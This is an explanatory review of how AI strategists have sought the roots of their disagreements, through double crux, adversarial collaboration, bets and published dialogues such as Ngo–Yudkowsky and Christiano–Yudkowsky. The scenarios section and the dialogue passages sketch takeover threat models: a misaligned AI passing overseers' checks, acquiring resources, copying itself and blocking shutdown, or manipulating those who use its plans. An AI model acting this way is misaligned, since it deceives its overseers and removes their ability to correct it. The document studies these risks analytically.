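# Attempts to find the roots of disagreement about AI strategy: double crux, dialogues, adversarial collaboration and bets

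## Cruxes, scenarios and the ways people have looked for them

People who have thought for years about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree by factors of a hundred or more about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. In April 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 of them together in two groups. The concerned group had eleven members, who were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. The skeptic group also had eleven, nine of them superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding records on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% in the skeptic group.

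The organizers chose these people because they disagreed, so the 250-fold gap doesn't show how opinion divides in the wider field. But figures from elsewhere are just as far apart. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects well-known AI researchers' estimates of "p(doom)", slang for the probability of catastrophe. They range from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, makes fun of the habit of making up a number for it, and quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk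 Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert on a standing panel gives a 5% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100.

These numbers refer to different outcomes. Irving means the death of everyone, while the panel's catastrophe is the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The 2023 project asked about an existential catastrophe, which Rosenberg and colleagues defined as either human extinction or a collapse of civilization. The collapse must begin before 2100 and last at least a million years without a break, with either world output below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars (roughly a hundredth of 2022 output) or a human population below one million.

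That is a very high bar, which an AI takeover that left two billion people alive, productive and powerless would not meet. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. The organizers also tried a lower bar, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the medians were 32% and 1%. The wording therefore explains some of the gap, but a factor of about thirty remains.

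How much the gap matters for policy depends on how much the policy would sacrifice. Suppose that a long pause in building larger AI systems would remove a tenth of the risk. For someone who puts the risk at 25%, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points; for someone at 0.1%, it lowers it by a hundredth of a point. If the catastrophe is the extinction of eight billion people, that is 200 million expected deaths averted on the first estimate and 800,000 on the second. Either estimate would justify a good deal of spending on safety tests, but giving up years of medical and economic progress is easy to justify only on the first. One of the 2023 skeptics argued that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying and a 25% chance call for the same response, since both are far too high. This seems right for measures like safety tests but wrong for ones as demanding as a long pause.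 A high estimate also doesn't determine by itself what a person will do. As *The Economics of p(doom)* points out, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all mentioned figures of about 10 to 25% and go on building AI.

### What a crux is

A crux is a claim that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. In an example from LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning, two people disagree about whether it is safe to swim in a lake. One believes there are crocodiles in it and the other believes there are none. Either would change their mind about swimming if they changed their mind about the crocodiles, so the claim that the lake has crocodiles is a double crux, meaning a crux for both people. They can then check the lake for crocodiles instead of arguing about swimming.

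Much of what people say in such an argument is irrelevant to the disagreement. One friend may prove with a thermometer that the water is freezing without changing the other's mind about crocodiles or safety. A claim can also be a crux for only one person. If the cautious swimmer also fears a strong current, proof that the lake has no crocodiles won't get her into the water, although proof that it does would still keep her friend out. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the training organization that devised the double-crux method, allows for messier cases, such as a person with eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough. Someone whose view of AI rests on many separate considerations may have no single crux.

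Forecasters work with probabilities, so they need a notion of crux that comes in degrees. For them, a question's importance as a crux depends on how far each possible answer would move their estimate, weighted by how likely that answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore distinguish cruxes from "red flags", which are events that would change a person's forecast a great deal but that the person thinks very unlikely. For example, an unexploded bomb on a lake bed would put anybody off swimming, but it doesn't explain why two people disagree about whether to swim there.

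### Scenarios of catastrophe

A scenario, or "threat model", is a causal account of how AI leads to catastrophe, including which systems are involved, what steps lead there, and how prevention fails. Two contrasting scenarios follow.

In one scenario, a company trains a very capable AI system that ends up pursuing a goal nobody intended. The system gives its overseers answers that pass their checks while it acquires money and computing power and makes copies of itself. By the time anyone tries to switch it off, it can stop them, and people never regain control.

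A small group that wants to kill huge numbers of people obtains an AI system that does whatever its users ask, and uses the system to build a weapon the group could never have built alone. The developer's safeguards fail to detect this, and the group carries out its attack before governments can respond.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse it is a user who intends harm, while in misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. To keep people from misusing dangerous abilities, a developer vets users, watches for suspicious requests and guards the model against theft. Vetting users does little against misalignment, so the paper proposes better ways for people to judge what a system is doing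 during training and, if training fails, restrictions like those a firm would place on an employee it did not trust.

Work on one danger can make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, take both dangers seriously and argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with people's goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that faithfully serves its users also serves those who want to kill people. They think some approaches could avoid this tradeoff. Where it holds, though, two people who both put the risk at 10% may want to fund quite different research, and each might consider the other's program dangerous. Two others may give probabilities that differ a hundredfold while picturing the same chain of events. Asking people for their cruxes is useful partly because a probability alone doesn't show what they expect to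 happen.

Many scenarios fit neither story. Shah and colleagues point to mixtures of the two, such as a misaligned system that recruits a human criminal to help it escape, and to harms for which no single person or system is at fault. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" to cover both cases in which AI systems undermine human control and cases in which people passively give it up.

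### Four formats and the records they leave

The published dialogue is the oldest of the formats in the AI debate. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length on a blog about whether takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, would be fast or slow. Because a dialogue leaves a transcript, anyone can check who claimed what and who conceded what. But Hanson and Yudkowsky were writing for an audience, and the reasons they gave may not be the ones that convinced them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, gives the same warning about its own material.

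CFAR published its account of double crux in 2016. In this method, two people who disagree search together for a claim that is a crux for both. They usually do this in private, leaving only a report by someone who took part or watched. People will try out half-formed thoughts in private that they would never post, but outsiders learn only what one person remembered and thought worth writing down.

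People have also long used bets. In a well-known one from 2017, Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan took opposite sides on whether the world will end by 2030. A bet produces a contract and eventually a result. Like forecasting questions, bets depend heavily on their resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the answer was yes or no. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel estimated when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count because the models had already been released. A settled bet shows who was right under the contract's wording, but it takes further argument to show that the wording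 captured the larger disagreement. Bets on extinction are also difficult because a pessimist who wins cannot collect.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree settle in advance, usually with a neutral moderator, what evidence would move each of them. The practice comes from psychology, where in 1988 Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, whose findings on goal-setting conflicted, designed four experiments together with Edwin Locke as the neutral party. The 2023 project applied the idea to AI risk over eight weeks, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) reports the study in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Each person gave a probability, with reasons, in answer to the same written question at the start and the end. A reader can therefore measure how far each person moved, which is very hard to do from a transcript. Unlike Latham and Erez, however,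 the participants could not run an experiment to find out whose forecast for the twenty-first century was better.

### Three questions and five headings

The same three questions apply to all of these records. What did the format surface? Who updated? And was the crux about a scenario?

People who use one of these formats may find a claim that neither side had put into words before. They may also find only a confusion about terms, which CFAR would still call a success, since some disagreements disappear once people say exactly what they mean.

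An update is a change in the probability a person gives to a claim. It is useful to ask what caused an update, because events that happen during a discussion can also change people's minds. Several of the 2023 participants who lowered their forecasts credited governments' growing attention to AI rather than the other side's arguments. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports how scholars answered when asked whether such a project had changed their own or their adversary's beliefs. About 34% described some updating, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Since only a minority of these academics reported a clear change of mind, even though many had studies to run, the lack of one after an argument about the year 2100 is weak evidence that the argument was bad.

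Deciding whether a crux was about a scenario requires knowing what else it could have been about. Most of the possibilities fall under five headings.

Cruxes about the scenario concern its causal story, such as whether AI systems will commonly develop goals that could lead to human extinction, or whether killing every last person would be difficult even for a very capable machine. Cruxes about timing arise when two people expect much the same story but put different dates on it. Cruxes about society's response concern what governments, companies and the public would do as the danger became visible. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel disagreed about this, with some expecting smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

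Some disagreements are about standards of evidence. Two people could agree on every experimental result to date and still disagree about whether a long theoretical argument should count for anything. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, notes that Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, some eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus. Science is slow because it admits only certain kinds of evidence. Cotra is very worried about AI, but she has some sympathy for critics who consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to guide policy. She suspects that a looser standard would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to good AI rules. But she also thinks the strict standard could get people killed in the case of AI, because the technology is advancing faster than the research on it.

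The last category is whom to trust. Few people can check every step of the case for or against AI risk, so most rely on other people's judgment. A person's crux may then be whether certain colleagues they respect change their minds.

Some claims fit under two headings. The speed of takeoff is partly a matter of timing, but it can also change the scenario, because nobody has time to react if takeoff lasts only a weekend. The test in such a case is whether the two people would agree if they changed only the date.

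Sources differ on where most of the disagreement lies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces disagreement about loss of control to different views of what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. That would place most of the disagreement within the scenario. *Why They Disagree* also finds mainly causal and predictive differences and few moral ones. Rosenberg and colleagues found such differences too, but also that the skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

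## Double crux: the method and its use on AI strategy

Duncan Sabien wrote CFAR's account of double crux while he was an instructor there and later revised it for the organization's handbook. In the handbook version, *Double Crux*, he points out that people who argue to win have a reason to hide how their beliefs fit together. They may list the reason that matters among ten others so that their opponent wastes time refuting those. Each person knows their own reasons far better than the other does, so they will get further if they tell each other which arguments could change their minds.

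The method has five steps. The first is for two people to find a disagreement, which may be only a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%. The second is to make it concrete by defining their terms, choosing a specific case and, if possible, asking what somebody should do. To show why terms need defining, Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

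Next, each person lists their own cruxes, ideally alone, and they compare lists. If the original claim is A, they look for a double crux, B, about which they also disagree. In the fourth step, they imagine that B is true, then that it is false, and watch for any reluctance to change their minds about A. If they notice none, they treat B as the new disagreement and start again, until they reach something they can look up or test.

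Sabien considers the method successful when both people accept the statements "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A", even if they still disagree about B. One reader of LessWrong's copy of *Double Crux* objected that this makes A and B logically equivalent, so B can't explain anything. They are equivalent in a sense, but only for these two people, given everything else they believe. B is useful because it is easier to check than A, just as looking for crocodiles is easier than settling whether a lake is "safe".

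### An example: taking a job at an AI company

Suppose Nina thinks people worried about AI should work at the companies building it, and Daniel thinks they shouldn't. Their disagreement is too vague to settle as stated. They have a friend, Priya, who is finishing a doctorate in computer science and has two job offers, one from the safety team of a leading AI company and one from a university. Nina and Daniel agree to ask which job would let her do more to reduce the risk of catastrophe over the next two years.

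They write their lists separately. Nina writes that company staff can study the strongest models before anyone else, and that a safety team can get a dangerous model held back. Daniel writes that a safety team can't get a model held back when the executives want to release it. He also thinks that Priya would stop criticizing the company in public. Akash makes a related argument in *Akash's Shortform*, that many people in AI safety hope to work at these companies one day, which discourages them from criticizing the companies now. Daniel's last reason is that elected governments have to deal with the danger. The campaigner Holly Elmore describes this as her own crux with many people in the field in *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers*, an interview with Liron Shapira.

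When they compare lists, they find two candidates. The first is that Priya would go quiet. Nina doubts it, but even when she imagines Priya never criticizing the company again, she would still tell her to take the job, so this is a crux only for Daniel. The second, that the safety team can get a dangerous model held back, is a double crux. Nina imagines learning that it can't, and realizes that early access to the models would be worth little to her if nobody acted on what Priya found. Daniel imagines a company that shelved a model for six months on its safety team's advice, and finds that he would tell Priya to take the job.

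They still disagree about it, so they ask why. Nina believes executives fear an accident that would ruin the company, while Daniel believes they fear a rival more. Their next candidate crux is whether the company would delay a model because its safety team objected, even if a rival were about to release an equally capable one. To check, they could look at the company's past releases and talk to people who have left. This crux belongs under society's response. They never had to discuss how AI would cause a catastrophe, and they may agree about that completely.

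### Ngo and Pace at the Berkeley REACH

Real conversations are messier than the method suggests. In 2018 Richard Ngo and Ben Pace held a public double crux at the Berkeley REACH, a community center in California, on the value of going into AI policy and strategy. Ngo, who later worked on OpenAI's governance team according to the podcast Manifold, was optimistic, and Pace was pessimistic. In *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, Ngo writes that they "didn't come anywhere near to finding a double crux" during the event. After a lot more discussion they found some more general cruxes about where impact comes from, and Pace endorsed the wording as broadly accurate.

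Pace's view rested on heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few extreme cases account for most of the total, as with wealth. He thought the impact of small groups had become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution, so people should put real effort into long shots that might have enormous effects. He didn't think AI policy was a good place to find such wins or to learn to look for them.

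Ngo disagreed with all of this to some degree. He accepted that success has become more heavy-tailed but thought that impact often hasn't, because someone else would usually have done much the same thing. He argued that without Facebook, MySpace would have become the leading social network. He also thought that people with an unusual goal can pursue it in ordinary ways, and that governments are the most powerful means available, citing the eradication of smallpox and the development of the internet. He expected AI to cause political and economic shocks while it was still less capable than people, and expected governments to panic in response and turn to whichever advisers had spent years preparing.

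Ngo traced these arguments to a disagreement about the bottleneck in AI safety. He thought researchers would probably find a technical solution, but that most solutions would need careful oversight, which he gave perhaps an even chance. Pace thought a technical solution unlikely, but expected people to implement it well if they found one. This difference could justify Ngo in favoring policy work and Pace in favoring technical research, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Ngo gives a solution a 70% chance and good implementation 50%, while Pace gives them 20% and 90%. Policy work that raises the chance of good implementation by ten percentage points then adds seven points to Ngo's overall chance of success and two to Pace's. Technical research that raises the chance of a solution by ten points adds five for Ngo and nine for Pace.

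Ngo also gave more weight than Pace to long timelines and slow takeoff, and he wanted a broader and more diverse community working on the problem. So they differed on timing, society's response and part of the scenario (whether the failure would be technical or one of oversight). But the argument about heavy tails is about how anyone changes the world, and it would have come up even if they had been discussing another problem, such as malaria.

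Probably none of these is a double crux in Sabien's sense. Ngo writes only that the disagreements about the bottleneck, timelines and takeoff "affect" their views on influencing governments, which is much weaker than saying that either man would switch sides if he changed his mind about one of them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, a commenter proposed a simpler crux, that perhaps Ngo and Pace disagreed about whether humanity was on course to survive. In this view, humanity should avoid gambles if it is on course to survive and take them if it is on course to fail. Someone pointed out in reply that better odds of survival are worth having in either case, so this couldn't fully explain the disagreement.

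The record is also lopsided. Ngo admits that he wrote much more about his own side, and Pace hadn't found time for a full response when LessWrong's moderators featured the piece. Pace had also put at most 30 hours of thought into policy as a career. The clearest change of mind on record was Ngo's. He retracted his claim that information technology had done little for productivity after a commenter challenged it, though the commenter had said at the outset that the point probably didn't matter to the main disagreement.

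Reports of other double-crux sessions on AI strategy are hard to find, but several things come close. *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"* (Constantin, 2017) describes Constantin's public session with John Salvatier at a CFAR alumni reunion, but they discussed the rationality community. *Double Cruxing the AI Foom debate* (2018) is an attempt by one person, who had changed sides a few times, to work out what would make takeoff fast or slow. It concludes that both are plausible and slow takeoff is more likely. *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity* (Shapira, 2026) is a debate from a June 2026 conference in Berkeley. Shapira split his case for extinction into three claims, which audience members challenged one by one, and the audience voted on when to replace each challenger. *No77e's Shortform* calls it a waste that nobody used double crux systematically in the 2021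 conversations organized around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group.

### Whether beliefs have a single crux

Ngo and Pace may have failed to find a double crux because there wasn't one. In *Contra double crux* (2017), Gregory Lewis argues that on hard questions where reasonable people differ, cruxes are rare and double cruxes much rarer. He says his own views on such questions rest on many considerations, and losing any one of them often wouldn't change his mind.

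Suppose a skeptic begins with even odds that AI will cause a catastrophe and then finds six independent reasons for doubt, each of which halves the odds. Her odds end at 1 to 64, or a probability of about 1.5%. If an opponent completely refutes one of the six reasons, her odds rise only to 1 to 32, or about 3%. He would have to refute all six to bring her back to 50%.

The EA Forum's *Sequence vs. cluster thinking* describes Holden Karnofsky's distinction between two ways of reasoning. Sequence thinking runs "A, and B, and C, therefore X" within a single model of the world, so the argument for X fails if any step is wrong. Cluster thinking combines many separate perspectives, none of which has to support the conclusion alone. Robin Hanson seems to use something like cluster thinking when he argues about AI. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, Shapira recalls asking him about one thing and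 getting "a whole reinforced lattice" of other claims in response.

Lewis also derives a consistency test. If C is strictly a crux for B, then B can't be true unless C is, so a consistent person must give C at least as high a probability as B. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, and names as their crux that it would cause a recession. If they are only 60% sure of the recession, they break this rule and must have other reasons for opposing the tax. Lewis offered to bet, at odds of five to one in CFAR's favor, that even people trained in the method would break the rule in more than a quarter of cases.

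Lewis also gives a real example of a one-sided crux, a bet he had with Carl Shulman about whether MIRI was doing good research. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially if he lost, but saw no reason why Shulman should do the same if Shulman lost. Lewis prefers an approach he has seen very good philosophers use, in which they each put forward their strongest considerations, start with those most likely to change someone's mind, and go on to the next when a topic stops being productive.

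CFAR's instructors replied that people's beliefs often depend on a crux more than they realize. Sabien argued that people collect justifications after they have made up their minds, and that one consideration may far outweigh the rest. Another instructor pointed out that many reasons can depend on a single assumption. Textbooks, school experiments and the laws of physics all give a person reason to believe that objects fall at 9.8 meters per second squared, but they become irrelevant if she learns that she is on the moon. The skeptic's six reasons might similarly depend on an assumption that the world usually changes slowly. If so, the reasons are not independent, and the arithmetic above overstates how firmly she should hold her view.

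This is a good reply, but an assumption broad enough to support six reasons is usually much harder to check than any one of them, and the purpose of moving from A to B was to find something checkable. The instructors' best cases were disagreements about practical decisions between people with similar goals, like Nina and Daniel's. Lewis's objection seems stronger for a forecast about the year 2100.

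### Evidence on whether it works

Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of double crux. The method "has yet to receive formal study", according to Sabien's handbook version, which appeared on LessWrong in 2022.

At CFAR workshops, 124 participants tried the method in pairs for about 20 minutes, on topics they chose themselves, and 49% reported finding a double crux. That is respectable, since Sabien had said he would lean toward abandoning the method if people could find one in only 10 to 25% of disagreements. But those who found one rated the value of the conversation at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and those who didn't rated it at 7.6, so most of what participants liked apparently didn't depend on finding a crux. A commenter on *Double Crux* had already suggested that the method may work mainly because it gives people a goal other than winning.

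CFAR also ran a comparison at one workshop, where two instructors taught half the group double crux while Sabien talked with the other half about how such conversations go wrong and what helps them go well. The instructors judged that the first half did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. However, Sabien's half wasn't told to turn their disagreements into concrete predictions, and that alone might explain the result. Lewis dismissed this sort of evidence almost entirely, because the instructors were judging their own product and the participants had often paid a good deal to attend. He compared it to a chiropractor's confidence in chiropractic. This seems a little harsh on the comparison, but the workshops tested the method on ordinary disagreements for only minutes at a time, whereas AI strategists have often held their views for years.

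The method had also spread very little by 2017, when Raemon, a sympathetic writer, asked in *Musings on Double Crux* why it had "failed to take root" beyond circles close to CFAR.

The evidence from double crux on AI strategy is mostly Ngo's report, which gives candidate cruxes. Whether the bottleneck is technical is a plausible crux, because it would explain why two people with the same aim preferred different work. But Ngo and Pace found it by introspection, and people can be wrong about why they believe things. Lewis's rule would catch some mistakes if they had attached probabilities to the claim and the conclusion, which they didn't. The surer test is to settle the claim and see who changes their mind. Sabien allows that two people might settle a crux conclusively and one of them might find that their original belief hasn't shifted. Nobody has yet settled whether the bottleneck is technical,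 so there is no way to tell whether Pace would have gone into policy if it weren't.

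## Published dialogues among AI safety researchers, 2008 to 2023

Published dialogues leave a fuller record than Ngo's report of his session with Pace. Nearly everyone in the dialogues below already thought advanced AI might be dangerous. They argued about how suddenly it would arrive and whether people could deal with the problems in time.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether a single AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because an AI system that was good enough at designing AI could improve itself, and the improved version would be better at finding the next improvement. One team's system might then go from below human ability to far above it before rivals or governments could react. Yudkowsky called this "foom"; the more formal name is recursive self-improvement. He also expected an AI to gain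 many abilities together. In a 2021 debate with Ngo, he recalled telling Hanson that people design cars even though they have no "Car Design Cortex" in the way they have a visual cortex.

Hanson expected something much more gradual. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Many people improved many technologies over decades or centuries, and each technology made others possible, as gears led to the steam engine and then to the railroad. He thought AI would need separate work for each kind of task, and that firms would buy and copy one another's advances, so no single project would get very far ahead.

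The crux was roughly whether intelligence depends on a few general insights, which one team might find, or on many specific skills that a whole economy has to build up. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky changed sides. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that even he had not expected events to go so far against Hanson, because GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating model of 2020, had a simpler design and generalized more widely than he had thought likely. But in a second conversation with Ngo, he also admitted a mistake. He had concentrated on self-improvement because it was his strongest reply to Hanson, and had missed the duller possibility that companies would make rapid progress by using far more computing power.

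Yudkowsky was judging a debate he had taken part in, and the evidence seems more mixed than he suggested. GPT-3 counts against Hanson's view that AI would need separate work for each task. But anyone with enough money can buy computing power, so progress that depends on it gives less reason to expect one project to get far ahead of all the others.

### The AI Impacts interviews, 2019

In 2019 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, interviewed five researchers about why advanced AI might turn out to be safe. They were Hanson, Paul Christiano, Adam Gleave, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper on misuse and misalignment. All of them seemed to expect AI to develop without a sudden jump. Shah's main reason for optimism was that people would probably fix problems as they appeared, and Christiano and Gleave mentioned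 this too. If AI improves gradually, early systems will fail while they are still too weak to do enormous damage, and researchers will have had a lot of practice correcting failures by the time a system could cause a catastrophe.

The interviewers had the impression that MIRI's researchers rejected both parts of this argument, expecting human-level AI to arrive fast, perhaps discontinuously, and developers who found a fault to patch over it and put the system back into use. The second claim matters even if the first is wrong, because years of warning don't help if developers ignore the warning signs. Shah and Christiano both said they might change their views after learning more about how institutions handle safety problems. The interviewers also noticed that little of the optimism rested on technical arguments. One argument for it was that AI advances through many small improvements rather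 than a sudden insight, which an economist might be better placed to judge than a safety researcher.

The interviewees were optimistic only by the standards of their field. Shah gave a 90% chance that AI would be safe without additional intervention. The remaining 10% is a hundred times the skeptic group's median in the 2023 project, although the two questions differed. Also, nobody in an interview has the job of arguing back. Shah and Gleave both said they understood other people's positions much less well than they would like, and several of the five said this about MIRI's views in particular.

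### Ngo and Yudkowsky on the difficulty of alignment

In late 2021 MIRI brought its researchers together with people from other groups in private chatrooms, then published the logs almost unedited. The first pair, Ngo and Yudkowsky, discussed how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make a very capable AI do what its developers intend. MIRI's Nate Soares moderated.

In his first log with Ngo, Yudkowsky expected that after somebody built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can, it would take at best three months to two years before so many groups had it that one of them would destroy the world. He argued that whoever built it first must therefore use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else. His example was building microscopic machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that AI runs on. He said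 he had a different act in mind and used this example partly so that he could assure people he wasn't planning it.

Nobody knows how to carry out such an act today, so the AI would have to work out how, by searching possible plans for one that reliably reaches the goal despite whatever might go wrong. Yudkowsky calls this "consequentialism", a use of the word unrelated to the moral theory. He argued that this ability is dangerous whatever the goal. If you train a system to drive red cars very well, it will also be able to drive blue cars, because the two skills are nearly the same. Similarly, an AI that can get around every obstacle to building nanomachines can probably get around the people who want to switch it off. Soares compared such a plan to a laser that refocuses itself in fog and corrects for mirrors to hit a distant target. The developers want it to correct for every mirror except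 the ones they placed themselves.

Ngo agreed that people would find it very hard to align an arbitrarily capable AI, but he doubted they would have to do it alone. He argued that humans seek power partly because they evolved in harsh environments and in societies that rewarded it, whereas companies train AI systems on things like text and mathematics, where power-seeking is rewarded much less. GPT-3 could already reason a little, though it hardly pursued goals at all. So AI systems might become far better than people at research before they became good at taking over the world, and could then help solve alignment. Yudkowsky replied that any AI able to help in this way would already be extremely dangerous, and Ngo said that this seemed to be a crux for him.

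They tested the idea on mathematics. Yudkowsky accepted that someone might build a superhuman theorem prover that had no goals in the outside world, and said that if proving a theorem could save humanity, he would prioritize that research over everything else. But scientists also have to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments, which he thought brought an AI much closer to the dangerous kind of planning. Since both men accepted that superhuman mathematics could be safe, even spectacular results in that field can't settle their disagreement.

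Ngo next suggested an AI that only describes plans for hypothetical situations and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this might be a little safer, but he said that anyone who entered the real situation as the hypothetical one would have the dangerous planner back without changing anything inside it. Ngo asked whether developers could train a system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would use the plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal if the AI could design nanomachines.

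After the second session, Soares wrote down what he thought the crux was. He described the AI systems of the time as memorizing a vast number of shallow patterns. He and Yudkowsky expected such systems to be too weak to save the world or destroy it, and expected the real danger to begin with a shift to deep, coherent, "laserlike" planners. He suspected that Ngo thought the shallow systems could do enough of the work of saving the world. If so, the crux is about how AI will develop, specifically whether there will be a long period in which it is capable enough to help with alignment and still safe enough to study.

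When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed the following week, they also disagreed about the evidence for expected utility theory, on which Yudkowsky's confidence partly rested. According to the theory, a coherent agent weighs each possible outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it. Ngo asked which successful predictions the theory had made in advance. Yudkowsky offered ordinary ones, such as that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect to happen. He thought it unreasonable to demand more when there are only two known cases of general optimization, natural selection and human beings. Ngo answered that people very easily overrate a theory that fits data they already have, and that testing it on new predictions is about the only reliable protection. Soares suggested that this might be a "meta-crux" about which observations justify which conclusions, and they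 moved on without resolving it.

Yudkowsky and Ngo also failed to resolve their disagreement about how governments would respond to AGI. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration had stopped American hospitals from using their own Covid tests early in the pandemic. Ngo said the same pandemic might show that governments will restrict a new technology at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk. He offered this as evidence that Yudkowsky was picking the gloomiest interpretation, not as his main prediction. Yudkowsky conceded that he had not foreseen lockdowns, but still thought it more likely than not that a government such as the American or British one would prepare for AGI no better than it had for pandemics before 2020.

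At the end, Ngo wrote that he had not yet changed his mind much. He expected to shift after thinking it over, though probably not most of the way to Yudkowsky's view. He had also become much less sure how far the two of them disagreed about the way AI systems think, and was surprised at how much seemed to depend on the speed of takeoff. Eleven days later, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* set out a case close to his starting position. It began by observing that AI had met several "grand challenges" with far less generality than people had thought necessary.

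Yudkowsky's clearest revision was to a forecast, in which he said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialized. Two months later he added a note calling this incautious and said instead that such an outcome would not surprise him. Driverless taxis have since become common in several American cities.

He also warned readers not to assume that the topic he discussed most was his main idea. He said he talks about whatever point the other person is stuck on, which was self-improvement with Hanson and consequentialism with Ngo. If he is right, a dialogue shows where its two participants disagree, and a different opponent would have led to a different crux.

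### Christiano and Yudkowsky on smooth or abrupt progress

Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". It defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the present rate of roughly 3%, output takes about 23 years to double.

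When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the essay in September 2021, Christiano based his case on competition. If a very powerful AI would be immensely profitable, a somewhat weaker one would also be worth a great deal, and somebody would build it first. He expected companies to eventually put trillions of dollars into the technology and find the easy improvements, so a newcomer with one clever idea couldn't leap far ahead. He also expected AI to take over more of AI research, and to overtake human researchers when it was making progress about as fast as they were. It might take a year to double the pace of research, then six months to double it again, then three. If every doubling takes half as long as the one before, the whole series fits into two years (12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months). Even a "slow" takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards, but people would see it coming.

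Yudkowsky agreed that there would be earlier and weaker systems, but argued that they would not necessarily have much effect. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but have not come close to reaching the moon. He also used the example of a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after ten thousand generations. If the average is 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. He argued that a self-improving AI could cross a similar threshold after a very small change in design.

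The other part of his answer was regulation. He argued that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and builders already know how to make cheap houses, but rules and bureaucracy stop them from doing more of either. He thought AI that was merely clever would run into the same obstacles, so he expected world output to stay on its usual trend until an AI became powerful enough to ignore the regulators, at which point everybody would die.

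When Christiano and Yudkowsky resumed a few days later, with Ajeya Cotra adding comments, they agreed that they differed partly over whether AGI would be more like an innovation or an industry. The three also discussed Go, the board game at which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as a sharp break in the trend. Christiano thought it was a modest one, in a field where hardly anyone had invested much, and estimated that DeepMind's programs were about five years ahead of schedule. He then redid the calculation. Go programs had been gaining around 200 points a year on the Elo scale, a measure of playing strength. AlphaZero, DeepMind's later system, was some 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounted to sixteen years' progress in about five. After allowing for extra hardware and a method of measurement that overstated AlphaZero's strength,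 he settled on ten years ahead, and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

This public update went against his own side, but it had no visible effect on his view of takeoff. He still held that big jumps become rarer as a technology attracts more money. He granted that the atomic bomb was an extreme case, but one country was already spending about a third of the world's munitions budget when it built the bomb. The Wright brothers' airplane, which Yudkowsky preferred as an example, had to become much better before it mattered to anyone.

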